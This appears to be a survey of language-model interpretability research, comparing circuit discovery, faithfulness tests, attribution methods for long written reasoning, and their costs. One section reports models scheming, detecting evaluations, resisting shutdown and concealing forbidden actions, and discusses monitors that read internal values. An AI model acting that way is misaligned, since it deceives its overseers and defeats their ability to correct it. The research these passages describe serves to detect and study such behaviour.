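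Part of this sensitivity arises because the replacement helps to define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with one of the compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC. This transformer calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. The edge seems unnecessary when its values are replaced with those from another prompt, because positions are the same in every prompt, but essential when they are replaced with zeros, which removes the position information. Conmy and colleagues had counted such edges as part of the true circuit, so ACDC appeared to fail when it used values from corrupted prompts. Once Miller and colleagues matched the true circuit to the type of replacement, ACDC and two other search methods recovered it perfectly.

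The same choice arises for the name task. Replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages over similar prompts tests only for the part that chooses between the names. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers report how they obtained it.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

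A faithfulness score that changes with the method could still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* with pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of more parts. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. For the task about years, they checked whether the circuit named a later year. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

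Geng and colleagues found the circuits by running four search methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models. The table shows the results when both measures used replacement values from other prompts.

| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss from choosing the more faithful circuit |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
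| Edge-SP (a learned mask) | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small. With 100 test prompts, one point is about one prompt, so most of these mistakes are between nearly equally good circuits. When the faithfulness test used zeros, it misranked 38% to 44% of pairs, and the average loss for Edge-SP grew to 11.8 points.

The second measure is also imperfect. It too runs the circuit with replaced signals, so neither measure shows how the parts behave inside the intact model. The two measures can also disagree for a harmless reason. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.001 from the model, but its answer is wrong. A circuit that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.49, but its answer is right. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness and worse on answer agreement, though it arguably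 resembles the model more. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that small changes near a tie can cause this kind of disagreement.

But near-ties can't explain the worst cases. Geng and colleagues also edited known circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. In one small model with a known mechanism, the zero-replacement test ranked the circuits wrongly in 72% of comparisons between the true circuit and an edited one. In those comparisons, the circuit it ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 points less often on average.

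Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still compute normally, but they receive unusual inputs from the replaced parts, and a circuit can score well because it handles those inputs. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked by faithfulness on both sets of prompts. They restored the model's original signals on some connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one combination corrected the ranking on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

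The circuits did not change, so the replaced signals must have contributed to the wrong rankings. But the pairs were not a random sample, and with 50 attempts, a ranking could be corrected by chance. We would also need to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking to tell whether restoration repairs rankings or merely disturbs them.

### Parts that every task needs

A circuit can be faithful and still reveal little about its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks include addition, picking the right name, and school science questions. Each task's circuit consists of the units that rank in the top 10% by EAP-IG score for at least half of its prompts. The researchers set each circuit's units to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on its own task and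 on the other five.

| Units | Share of a typical prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra damage from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and layers were stable from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit, such as the one for addition, hurt a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but differed greatly between prompts. A second search method, based on relevance propagation, gave a similar contrast (5.4 and 26.8 points). In the one model where the researchers tested them, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

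The overlap comes mainly from the MLP layers, which made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers, so circuits of about 23 components drawn almost entirely from them can't differ much. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink.

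The best reply is that a model may well reuse the same general operations for many tasks, and this reuse is worth studying. A shared part can be a real part of how the model does each task. But earlier studies took overlap between circuits as a sign that two tasks share an algorithm, and that inference looks unsafe if the circuits for addition and science questions overlap too. This objection applies less to Wang and colleagues' name circuit, because that circuit contains only attention heads.

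### One task, several mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked whether a faithful circuit has to be a single mechanism. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for addition and for recalling which object is in a labelled box, each with 5% of the model's edges. They then ran the same search on an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt.

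| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | -0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works for both tasks, although neither separate circuit works for the other's task. About 98% of the mixed circuit's edges also appear in at least one of the separate circuits, so the search had mostly merged two mechanisms. A reader couldn't detect this merging from the mixed circuit and its scores alone.

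This is consistent with the finding that circuits aren't specific, because removing a circuit tests whether its parts are necessary, not whether they are sufficient. An MLP layer can be necessary for both the addition and boxes tasks without being enough for either. Rai and colleagues also selected edges, which can differ between tasks even when the components at both ends are the same.

Mixing can also happen by accident, if the model uses different mechanisms for prompts that people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the number of items or the kind of words. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. The table shows the number of pairs in which both circuits worked on the other variant, only one did, or neither did.

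| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first of the listed objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Rai and colleagues counted any drop larger than sampling noise as a failure, so the total also includes mild cases. When transfer works in only one direction, the model doesn't necessarily use two mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two didn't handle sums of three, perhaps because the harder task uses everything the easier one does and more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest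 evidence of separate mechanisms.

The proposed remedy is to cluster the prompts by their EAP-IG scores, then find one circuit per cluster. The clusters mostly separated the two variants in all seven of those pairs. The circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven, while circuits from random groups showed a division in two. The method is therefore useful for generating hypotheses, but it can't yet reliably show how many mechanisms a task involves. It also depends on gradient attribution being accurate for each individual prompt.

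### Many circuits for the same behaviour

Restricting the prompts to a single mechanism would still not guarantee a single circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. In one network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly when run alone. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns every neuron a logical operation such as AND or OR.

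The problem grew as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. In one network, two of the formulas that fitted the neurons perfectly were "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". Both refer to the same two neurons and differ only in which state of each neuron they call "true", so they describe the same mechanism. Some of the 85 circuits may likewise be other circuits with a few unneeded connections added. Méloux and colleagues note that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

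Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. They learned a mask over the edges for the name task, then a second mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Both circuits gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. After 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues still regard such circuits as causally relevant, but see each as one valid account among many.

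The number of rival circuits depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce. These circuits only had to rank two names correctly. Using another mask method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained to give the right answer with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined edges when trained to give the right answer, and 34% when trained to match the probabilities. A stricter test therefore rules out some rivals but still leaves more than one circuit that passes.

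Chen and colleagues also argue that the rival circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active when the model runs normally, but their own results leave room for doubt. Removing the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%, about as good as guessing. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, the model should still be accurate. The second circuit apparently works when almost everything else is switched off, but not when only the first circuit is removed.

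Their smallest circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time, but by a method the model may hardly use. Its three edges lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In this circuit its queries and keys receive no information about the text, so it should attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers "John" more. Counting names gives the right answer on most prompts, but it isn't how the name movers in the full model work.

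### Telling rival circuits apart

A toy example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why rival circuits pass the usual test and how they could be told apart. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The table shows the output of the full model and of three possible circuits, with any node outside the circuit fixed at 0.

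| Situation | Full model | Circuit with A | Circuit with B | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, but A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, but B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows show the ordinary faithfulness test, which all three circuits pass. Choosing the smallest circuit would rule out the one with both nodes, which is the only complete one, and leave the other two tied. Forcing individual nodes to new values, as in the last two rows, distinguishes the complete circuit from the others.

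Wang and colleagues' completeness test uses similar logic. But the toy example has only two nodes. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish all the rival explanations, and some parts may be redundant only on certain prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, or at least state that theirs is one of several.

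### Explanations of untrained networks

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar results for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Attribution maps can look as convincing for these networks as for trained ones, and exhaustive searches of toy networks with random weights have also found explanations. This warning applies to both attribution and circuit discovery.

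The proposed safeguard is a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network and count how many of the resulting explanations score at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, $p$ is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none of them matches the real network and 2/21 (about 0.095) if one does, so a single match is enough to fail at the usual threshold of 0.05.

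The paper demonstrates the test on probes, not circuits. Probes are simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal values. At every layer of BERT, they told positive from negative film reviews far better than chance. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, presumably because a review's words still reveal the answer after passing through random layers.

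For circuits, researchers would have to decide what to compare, because an untrained GPT-2 can't predict the right name and a circuit in it could only reproduce meaningless outputs. That also suggests a reply to the objection, since an untrained network hasn't learned any capitals and no search of it could lead to a result like the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento" that Lindsey and colleagues produced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A specific prediction about what the model will output after a change is therefore less prone to this error than a faithfulness score.

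### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim about circuits is that their parts matter causally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that removing a task's circuit of heads and layers hurt accuracy clearly more than removing the same number of random components of the same types on five of six tasks, the exception being evaluating logical expressions. This doesn't mean that a part matters only for the task its circuit was found for.

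Each circuit has to be tested to see whether its parts suffice, and the result holds only for the replacement and prompts used in the test. When Geng and colleagues tested circuits found by hand, the name circuit gave the model's answer on 99% of new prompts, but a circuit for completing Python documentation did so only 34% of the time. Even a circuit that usually gives the right answer on its own may not be what the model normally relies on, as the three-edge circuit shows.

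Researchers cannot assume by default that a circuit is the only account of a behaviour. They would need evidence against specific rival accounts, such as results from interventions for which the accounts predict different outcomes. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model, since several circuits could serve equally well. It matters more to someone who wants to know why the model reached a particular decision, because two faithful circuits could support different explanations of it.

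## Which jobs now done by attribution can circuits or attention do?

A circuit may be good enough for a practical task even if it isn't the only possible account of a behaviour. People use attribution to find the passage behind an answer, catch a model relying on the wrong cue, trace an answer back through written reasoning, and investigate misbehaviour. These jobs require different amounts of detail, and the people who do them have different levels of access to the model.

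### Showing which passage an answer rests on

Someone who asks a chatbot about a long document wants to know which passage to check. ContextCite finds it with ablations, while AT2 and MechLight use selected attention heads. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), tested how well such scores hold up as the document gets longer. They hid a made-up password in unrelated text and asked the model for it at the end. Only the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question should matter, so they measured how much of the total score these parts received:

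$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score of the instructions, password sentence and question}}{\text{score of all tokens}}$$

Seven methods were tested on Llama 2 7B, including gradient times input, AtMan, a Shapley method and AT2. Even in the shortest texts, more than half of the total score went to irrelevant tokens, especially common words such as "the" and the ends of sentences. The hit ratio fell steeply beyond about 1,000 tokens. Beyond 2,000, several methods did barely better than giving every token the same score, and at 10,000 tokens more than 90% of the score could go to irrelevant text.

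Part of this decline comes from text length alone. Suppose a method gives each of 100 relevant tokens a score of 20 and every other token a score of 1. The hit ratio, which is the relevant tokens' share of the total score, is 2,000 / 2,400 = 83% in a text of 500 tokens, 34% in one of 4,000, and 17% in one of 10,000, although the method ranks every relevant token first each time. A tool that highlights only the top tokens would still work perfectly, but one that adds up the scores in each passage could fail, because a long irrelevant passage can outscore a short relevant one.

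The test also assumes that the irrelevant text has no effect on the answer. Its meaning has none, but models can use punctuation and other tokens with little meaning as attention sinks, so some of the score assigned to these tokens may be accurate.

Zhang and colleagues' own method changes attention instead of reading it. They first gave the model three conflicting passwords, and the first was the most probable answer. When they raised the query-key scores of the second password's sentence, that password's probability rose from about 14% to about 40% and overtook the first. (Dangal and Shakya saw no overall benefit from a similar boost, but they applied it to function words and punctuation.) The method therefore gives each token an adjustable bonus, shared by all heads and layers, and searches for the smallest bonuses that make the answer most probable. Tokens that need a large bonus count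 as important. The method was 10% to 30% more accurate than existing methods, but it has to run a new search for each output it explains.

### Models that only return text

Gradients, attention weights and circuits all require access to the model's internals. Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that takes in and returns text. Outsiders can study these models only with perturbation, among the approaches compared here.

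*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) adapts LIME and SHAP to this situation. One difficulty is that the output is text rather than a number. If the interface doesn't return probabilities, a user can instead measure how similar the response to an altered input is to the original response. The other difficulty is that long inputs require many runs. The method reduces that number by scoring large pieces of text first and then splitting only the important ones.

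Each run is still a separate request to the model. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid these requests when explaining a response by training two small networks in advance:

1. They collect prompts and the model's responses to them.
2. One network learns to score how well a prompt and a response fit together, by comparing real pairs with mismatched ones.
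3. The other network learns to choose prompt sentences that fit a given part of the response well, while the sentences it leaves out fit badly.

After training, the second network explains a response in a single pass. Rezaee and colleagues report that its explanations are competitive in quality with those of existing methods, but they describe the method as observational, not causal. The network learns which sentences tend to go together, so it might select a sentence that supports the answer even if the model answered from memory. That may be enough for a reader who wants to check a claim, but not for one who wants to know what caused the model to make it.

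### Finding reliance on an irrelevant cue

LIME revealed that a classifier was recognizing posts about atheism by the word "Posting". Attribution is well suited to finding such cues when they are visible words. Attention weights are less reliable for this, since Pruthi and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to put little attention on "he" and "she" while still depending on them.

Researchers can also use a circuit to stop a model from relying on a misleading cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the internal values of a small language model to tell the biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. When they tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it got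 the profession right only about 62% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender about 87% of the time.

Marks and colleagues looked for the circuit behind the classifier's answers, using sparse autoencoder features as the units. A person then read the texts that activated each feature and switched off dozens of features that related to gender and not to the job.

| Classifier | Gets the profession right | Matches gender (50% is chance) |
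|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 87% |
| Gender features switched off | 88% | 54% |
| Retrained with those features off | 93% | 52% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93% | 49% |

The correction worked as well as training on balanced data and needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Token scores could have shown that the classifier relied on "she", but deleting "she" would leave first names and other hints in the text. A feature for gender can cover many of these hints. The method still depends on attribution because Marks and colleagues used gradient-based estimates to find the features that mattered.

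Later results were less encouraging. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the company's interpretability team expected classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Using such features to make models forget specific knowledge also worked poorly. These classifiers differ from the one in the gender experiment, where a person chose which features to discard. But the team concludes that someone who already knows what to look for is better off building a dataset for it. Someone who suspects a gender bias, for example, could collect balanced biographies. The features are more useful for finding cues that nobody suspected, or where balanced data don't exist.

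### Why written reasoning absorbs the credit

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model reasons "so the director is Martha Coolidge" and then answers a question about the name "Martha", the answer depends most directly on that reasoning. An attribution method that scores all earlier tokens will credit most of the answer to the reasoning and little to the document that contained the name.

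In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to explain Qwen3 8B's final answer on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. As the model's reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. The scores on the input also became less accurate. When they ranked only the input tokens, the top 10% contained 26% of the important ones if the model answered directly and below 10% if it reasoned first, although both answers were correct.

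### Passing the credit back to the prompt

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses a method called CAGE to pass credit back through a graph. CAGE's graphs connect pieces of text, while Anthropic's attribution graphs connect features, so "token graphs" is a clearer name for CAGE's. The method applies an ordinary attribution method to every token or sentence the model generates, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

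Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning before its answer. With made-up numbers, the shares could be:

| | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for the reasoning | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Credit for the answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

Earlier methods drop the last column and rank sentence 2 first. CAGE divides the reasoning's 0.8 in the same proportions as the credit for the reasoning itself. Sentence 1 then gets 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77 and sentence 2 gets 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.23, so the order is reversed. If $A$ is the matrix of all the shares, the general formula is

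$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Ameisen and colleagues prune attribution graphs with the same sum. Walker and Ewetz cite attention rollout as a precedent, and they describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not a reading of the model's internal computation.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on school maths problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They measured how many of the needed sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved the result in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, by 40% on average. The gains averaged 87% for the two methods that replace text and measure the drop in probability, but only 6% for the two that use integrated gradients. The measure assumes that every needed sentence matters equally to the model, which may not be true. CAGE also did better in all 80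 deletion tests that Walker and Ewetz report for the maths problems and two other datasets, usually by a modest margin.

CAGE needs a separate attribution for every generated token or sentence, which takes too long for reasoning of thousands of tokens. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a response of 5,000 tokens. Their method, FlashTrace, explains a whole stretch of text at once. If $S$ is the set of positions to explain, then the total that a head copies from token $j$ to all of them is

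$$\sum_{i \in S} a_{i,j}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{i,j}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the vector that the head copies. The vector is the same for every position in $S$, so FlashTrace adds up the attention weights first and computes each vector only once. It then scores a contribution $Z$ by how much shorter the total $Y$ would be without it:

$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert Y \rVert_1 - \lVert Y - Z \rVert_1\right)$$

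Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For $Y = (3, 1)$ and $Z = (2, 0)$, the score is 4 - 2 = 2. The score is 0 for a contribution that works against the total, such as $(-1, 0)$, so FlashTrace doesn't show when a contribution opposes the total.

FlashTrace traces an answer back through the reasoning by repeating the procedure. It first explains the answer, then explains the reasoning tokens that received credit, weighted by their scores. Each repetition takes about as much computation as one forward pass, and Pan and colleagues report a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods. FlashTrace is mainly attention-based, since it tracks what each head copies and doesn't use gradients. Its success suggests that attention can do this job when the method also accounts for the copied vectors, the residual stream and the MLP layers.

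### Comparing two runs

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the newest method for long responses, returns to comparing two inputs. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which the tokens to be explained are masked, keeping the response fixed. It then works backwards through the network, using the slope of the line between the two runs instead of the slope at a single point that ordinary gradients use.

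In the film review with "awful" and "dreadful", the output was $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. From the masked review to the original, the sum rises from 0 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 0.5. Each word's input rises by 1, so each word gets a score of 0.5, whereas the gradient at the original input is 0. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the total change in the response's log-probability.

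Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3 8B. The table shows how much of the annotated evidence five of them found within a fixed share of the text. The share was 10% for the lookup tasks, 10% to 30% for the tasks that follow a chain of variable assignments, and 30% for HotpotQA. A HotpotQA question counts only if the method finds all the evidence.

| Method | Looking up 2 facts | Looking up 8 facts | Following variables | HotpotQA |
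|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 39% | 1% | 30% | 35% |
| AttnLRP | 21% | 8% | 79% | 88% |
| Information flow routes | 47% | 1% | 79% | 85% |
| FlashTrace | 46% | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| DeltaTrace | 67% | 14% | 88% | 85% |

DeltaTrace did best on all the lookup and variable tasks. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP led by only one question out of 48. Perturbation did poorly, probably because the written reasoning often repeats the evidence, so masking the original hardly changes the answer's probability. All the methods struggled with eight facts, although eight facts also take up more of the fixed 10% than two do.

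Information flow routes, the method on which FlashTrace builds, did little better than a random order on the circuit benchmark. But here it found at least as much evidence as FlashTrace in three of the four columns, all but the task with eight facts. A method can therefore be poor at choosing internal connections and still be useful for finding text. The results also cast some doubt on how much FlashTrace's extra hops help, though FlashTrace did better than information flow routes on 12 of 13 tasks in a deletion test.

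A user may also want to know which steps in a model's reasoning led to a later step. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) estimate this using only forward passes, and the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of steps. They found their estimates more faithful than those of other methods across four reasoning models.

### What counts as input?

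Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone states five things: the number being explained, what is held constant, which part of the output is the target, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive credit.

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens can receive credit, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because these words help predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive credit, "black" gets the most. Both results are correct answers to different questions.

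On 120 factual questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit for its next tokens and the question received 25%. Nguyen calls treating such scores as evidence about the prompt the self-attribution fallacy. For example, a developer investigating an invented fact in a summary might see most of the credit on the summary's earlier words and conclude that the source document played no part. The developer might then change how the model generates text, even though a misleading sentence in the document caused the error.

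CAGE and DeltaTrace explain different things in their main form. CAGE starts from the credit for a chosen part of the output and passes it back through the reasoning. DeltaTrace usually explains the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. Both hold the model's text fixed, as FlashTrace does. None of the three shows whether the model would have reasoned its way to the same answer without a given sentence. To find out, someone has to remove the sentence and let the model reason again, preferably several times, since responses vary.

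Circuits are not yet an alternative to attribution methods for long reasoning. An attribution graph explains one output token, so explaining a 5,000-token response would take thousands of graphs, which people would have to interpret. Google DeepMind says that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with long written reasoning.

### Investigating misbehaviour

An investigator may have to explain why a model deceived a user or broke a rule. Token scores can point to the part of the prompt that triggered the behaviour, but the explanation may involve something that isn't in the text, such as the model's belief that it is being tested. Circuits should have their greatest advantage here, but two of the leading teams that worked on them have changed direction.

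Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of problems with measurable results. It was disappointed with progress toward that goal, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct a model's internal values with substantial errors, and backup components make ablation results hard to interpret. The team also saw no sign that models designed to be readable would become affordable at the scale of leading systems. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly, such as scheming and awareness of being tested.

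The team recommends starting with the simplest tools and adding complexity only if they fail. Its examples of simple tools are prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes, and steering (adding a direction to the model's internal values, or subtracting one, while the model runs).

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. The experiment didn't require a circuit for the behaviour, but it also doesn't explain how the model recognizes a test.

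Some work that Google DeepMind recommends resembles perturbation attribution. For example, to study why a model resisted shutdown, the team looked for a minimal change to the prompt that would alter the behaviour predictably. Unlike leave-one-out, this approach starts from a hypothesis about the cause and lets the model act again, so it also covers the reasoning between the prompt and the action.

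In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains a similar shift at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why.

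Another reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to develop monitors that inspect internal values directly. Its position differs somewhat from that of Google DeepMind a year earlier, which recommended reading the reasoning as one of the first steps.

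The Jacobian lens, one of the team's recent tools, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It averages derivatives over many token positions, and an improved version groups similar internal values first and calculates the derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The lens therefore uses the mathematics of attribution, but it produces a list of concepts rather than scores for the input. It could show that a model was representing "test" at some layer, but someone would still have to change that representation to find out whether it affected the output.

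Goodfire disagrees that full understanding is out of reach. Cammarata argues that the outlook is far better than the field had feared, citing an image network whose last layer once had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. If language models turn out to be similar, circuits made of neurons could become more practical for investigations. For now, both laboratories have chosen tools that work without full understanding.

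### Access and cost

Perturbation needs many model runs for each response, while AT2 and feature circuits require most of their computation in advance.

Gradient methods also have a problem with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their MLP blocks. Nguyen found that integrated gradients attributions on such a model no longer reliably summed to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, because the choice of blocks can change along the path between them. Keeping the choice fixed substantially reduced the error. DeltaTrace avoids the long path. In a test on 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds and used 18.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 gigabytes for FlashTrace with one hop.

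| Approach | Access needed | Cost | Jobs it can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attribution | Text interface, preferably with probabilities | Often 32 or more runs per response | Finding the passage, including in closed models; testing a suspected trigger |
| Gradient attribution | Model weights | One backward pass for simple gradients, 20 to 300 for integrated gradients | Finding the passage; spotting a cue that is visible in the text |
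| DeltaTrace | Model weights | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Tracing a long response to the prompt, with support and opposition |
| Averaged attention | Attention weights | Almost none | A rough first look |
| AT2 | Attention weights, and ablations for training | About 64,000 forward passes once, then less than half a pass per response | Finding the passage for many users |
| FlashTrace | Attention weights and internal vectors | About one forward pass per hop | Tracing a long response to the prompt |
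| Feature circuits | Model weights and trained features | For a cross-layer transcoder, about 210 H100 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters, then a person's time for each graph | Finding and removing an unsuspected cue; showing steps that aren't in the text |
| Probes and steering | Internal values | From one pair of prompts to a labelled dataset | Testing whether a suspected concept is present or affects behaviour |
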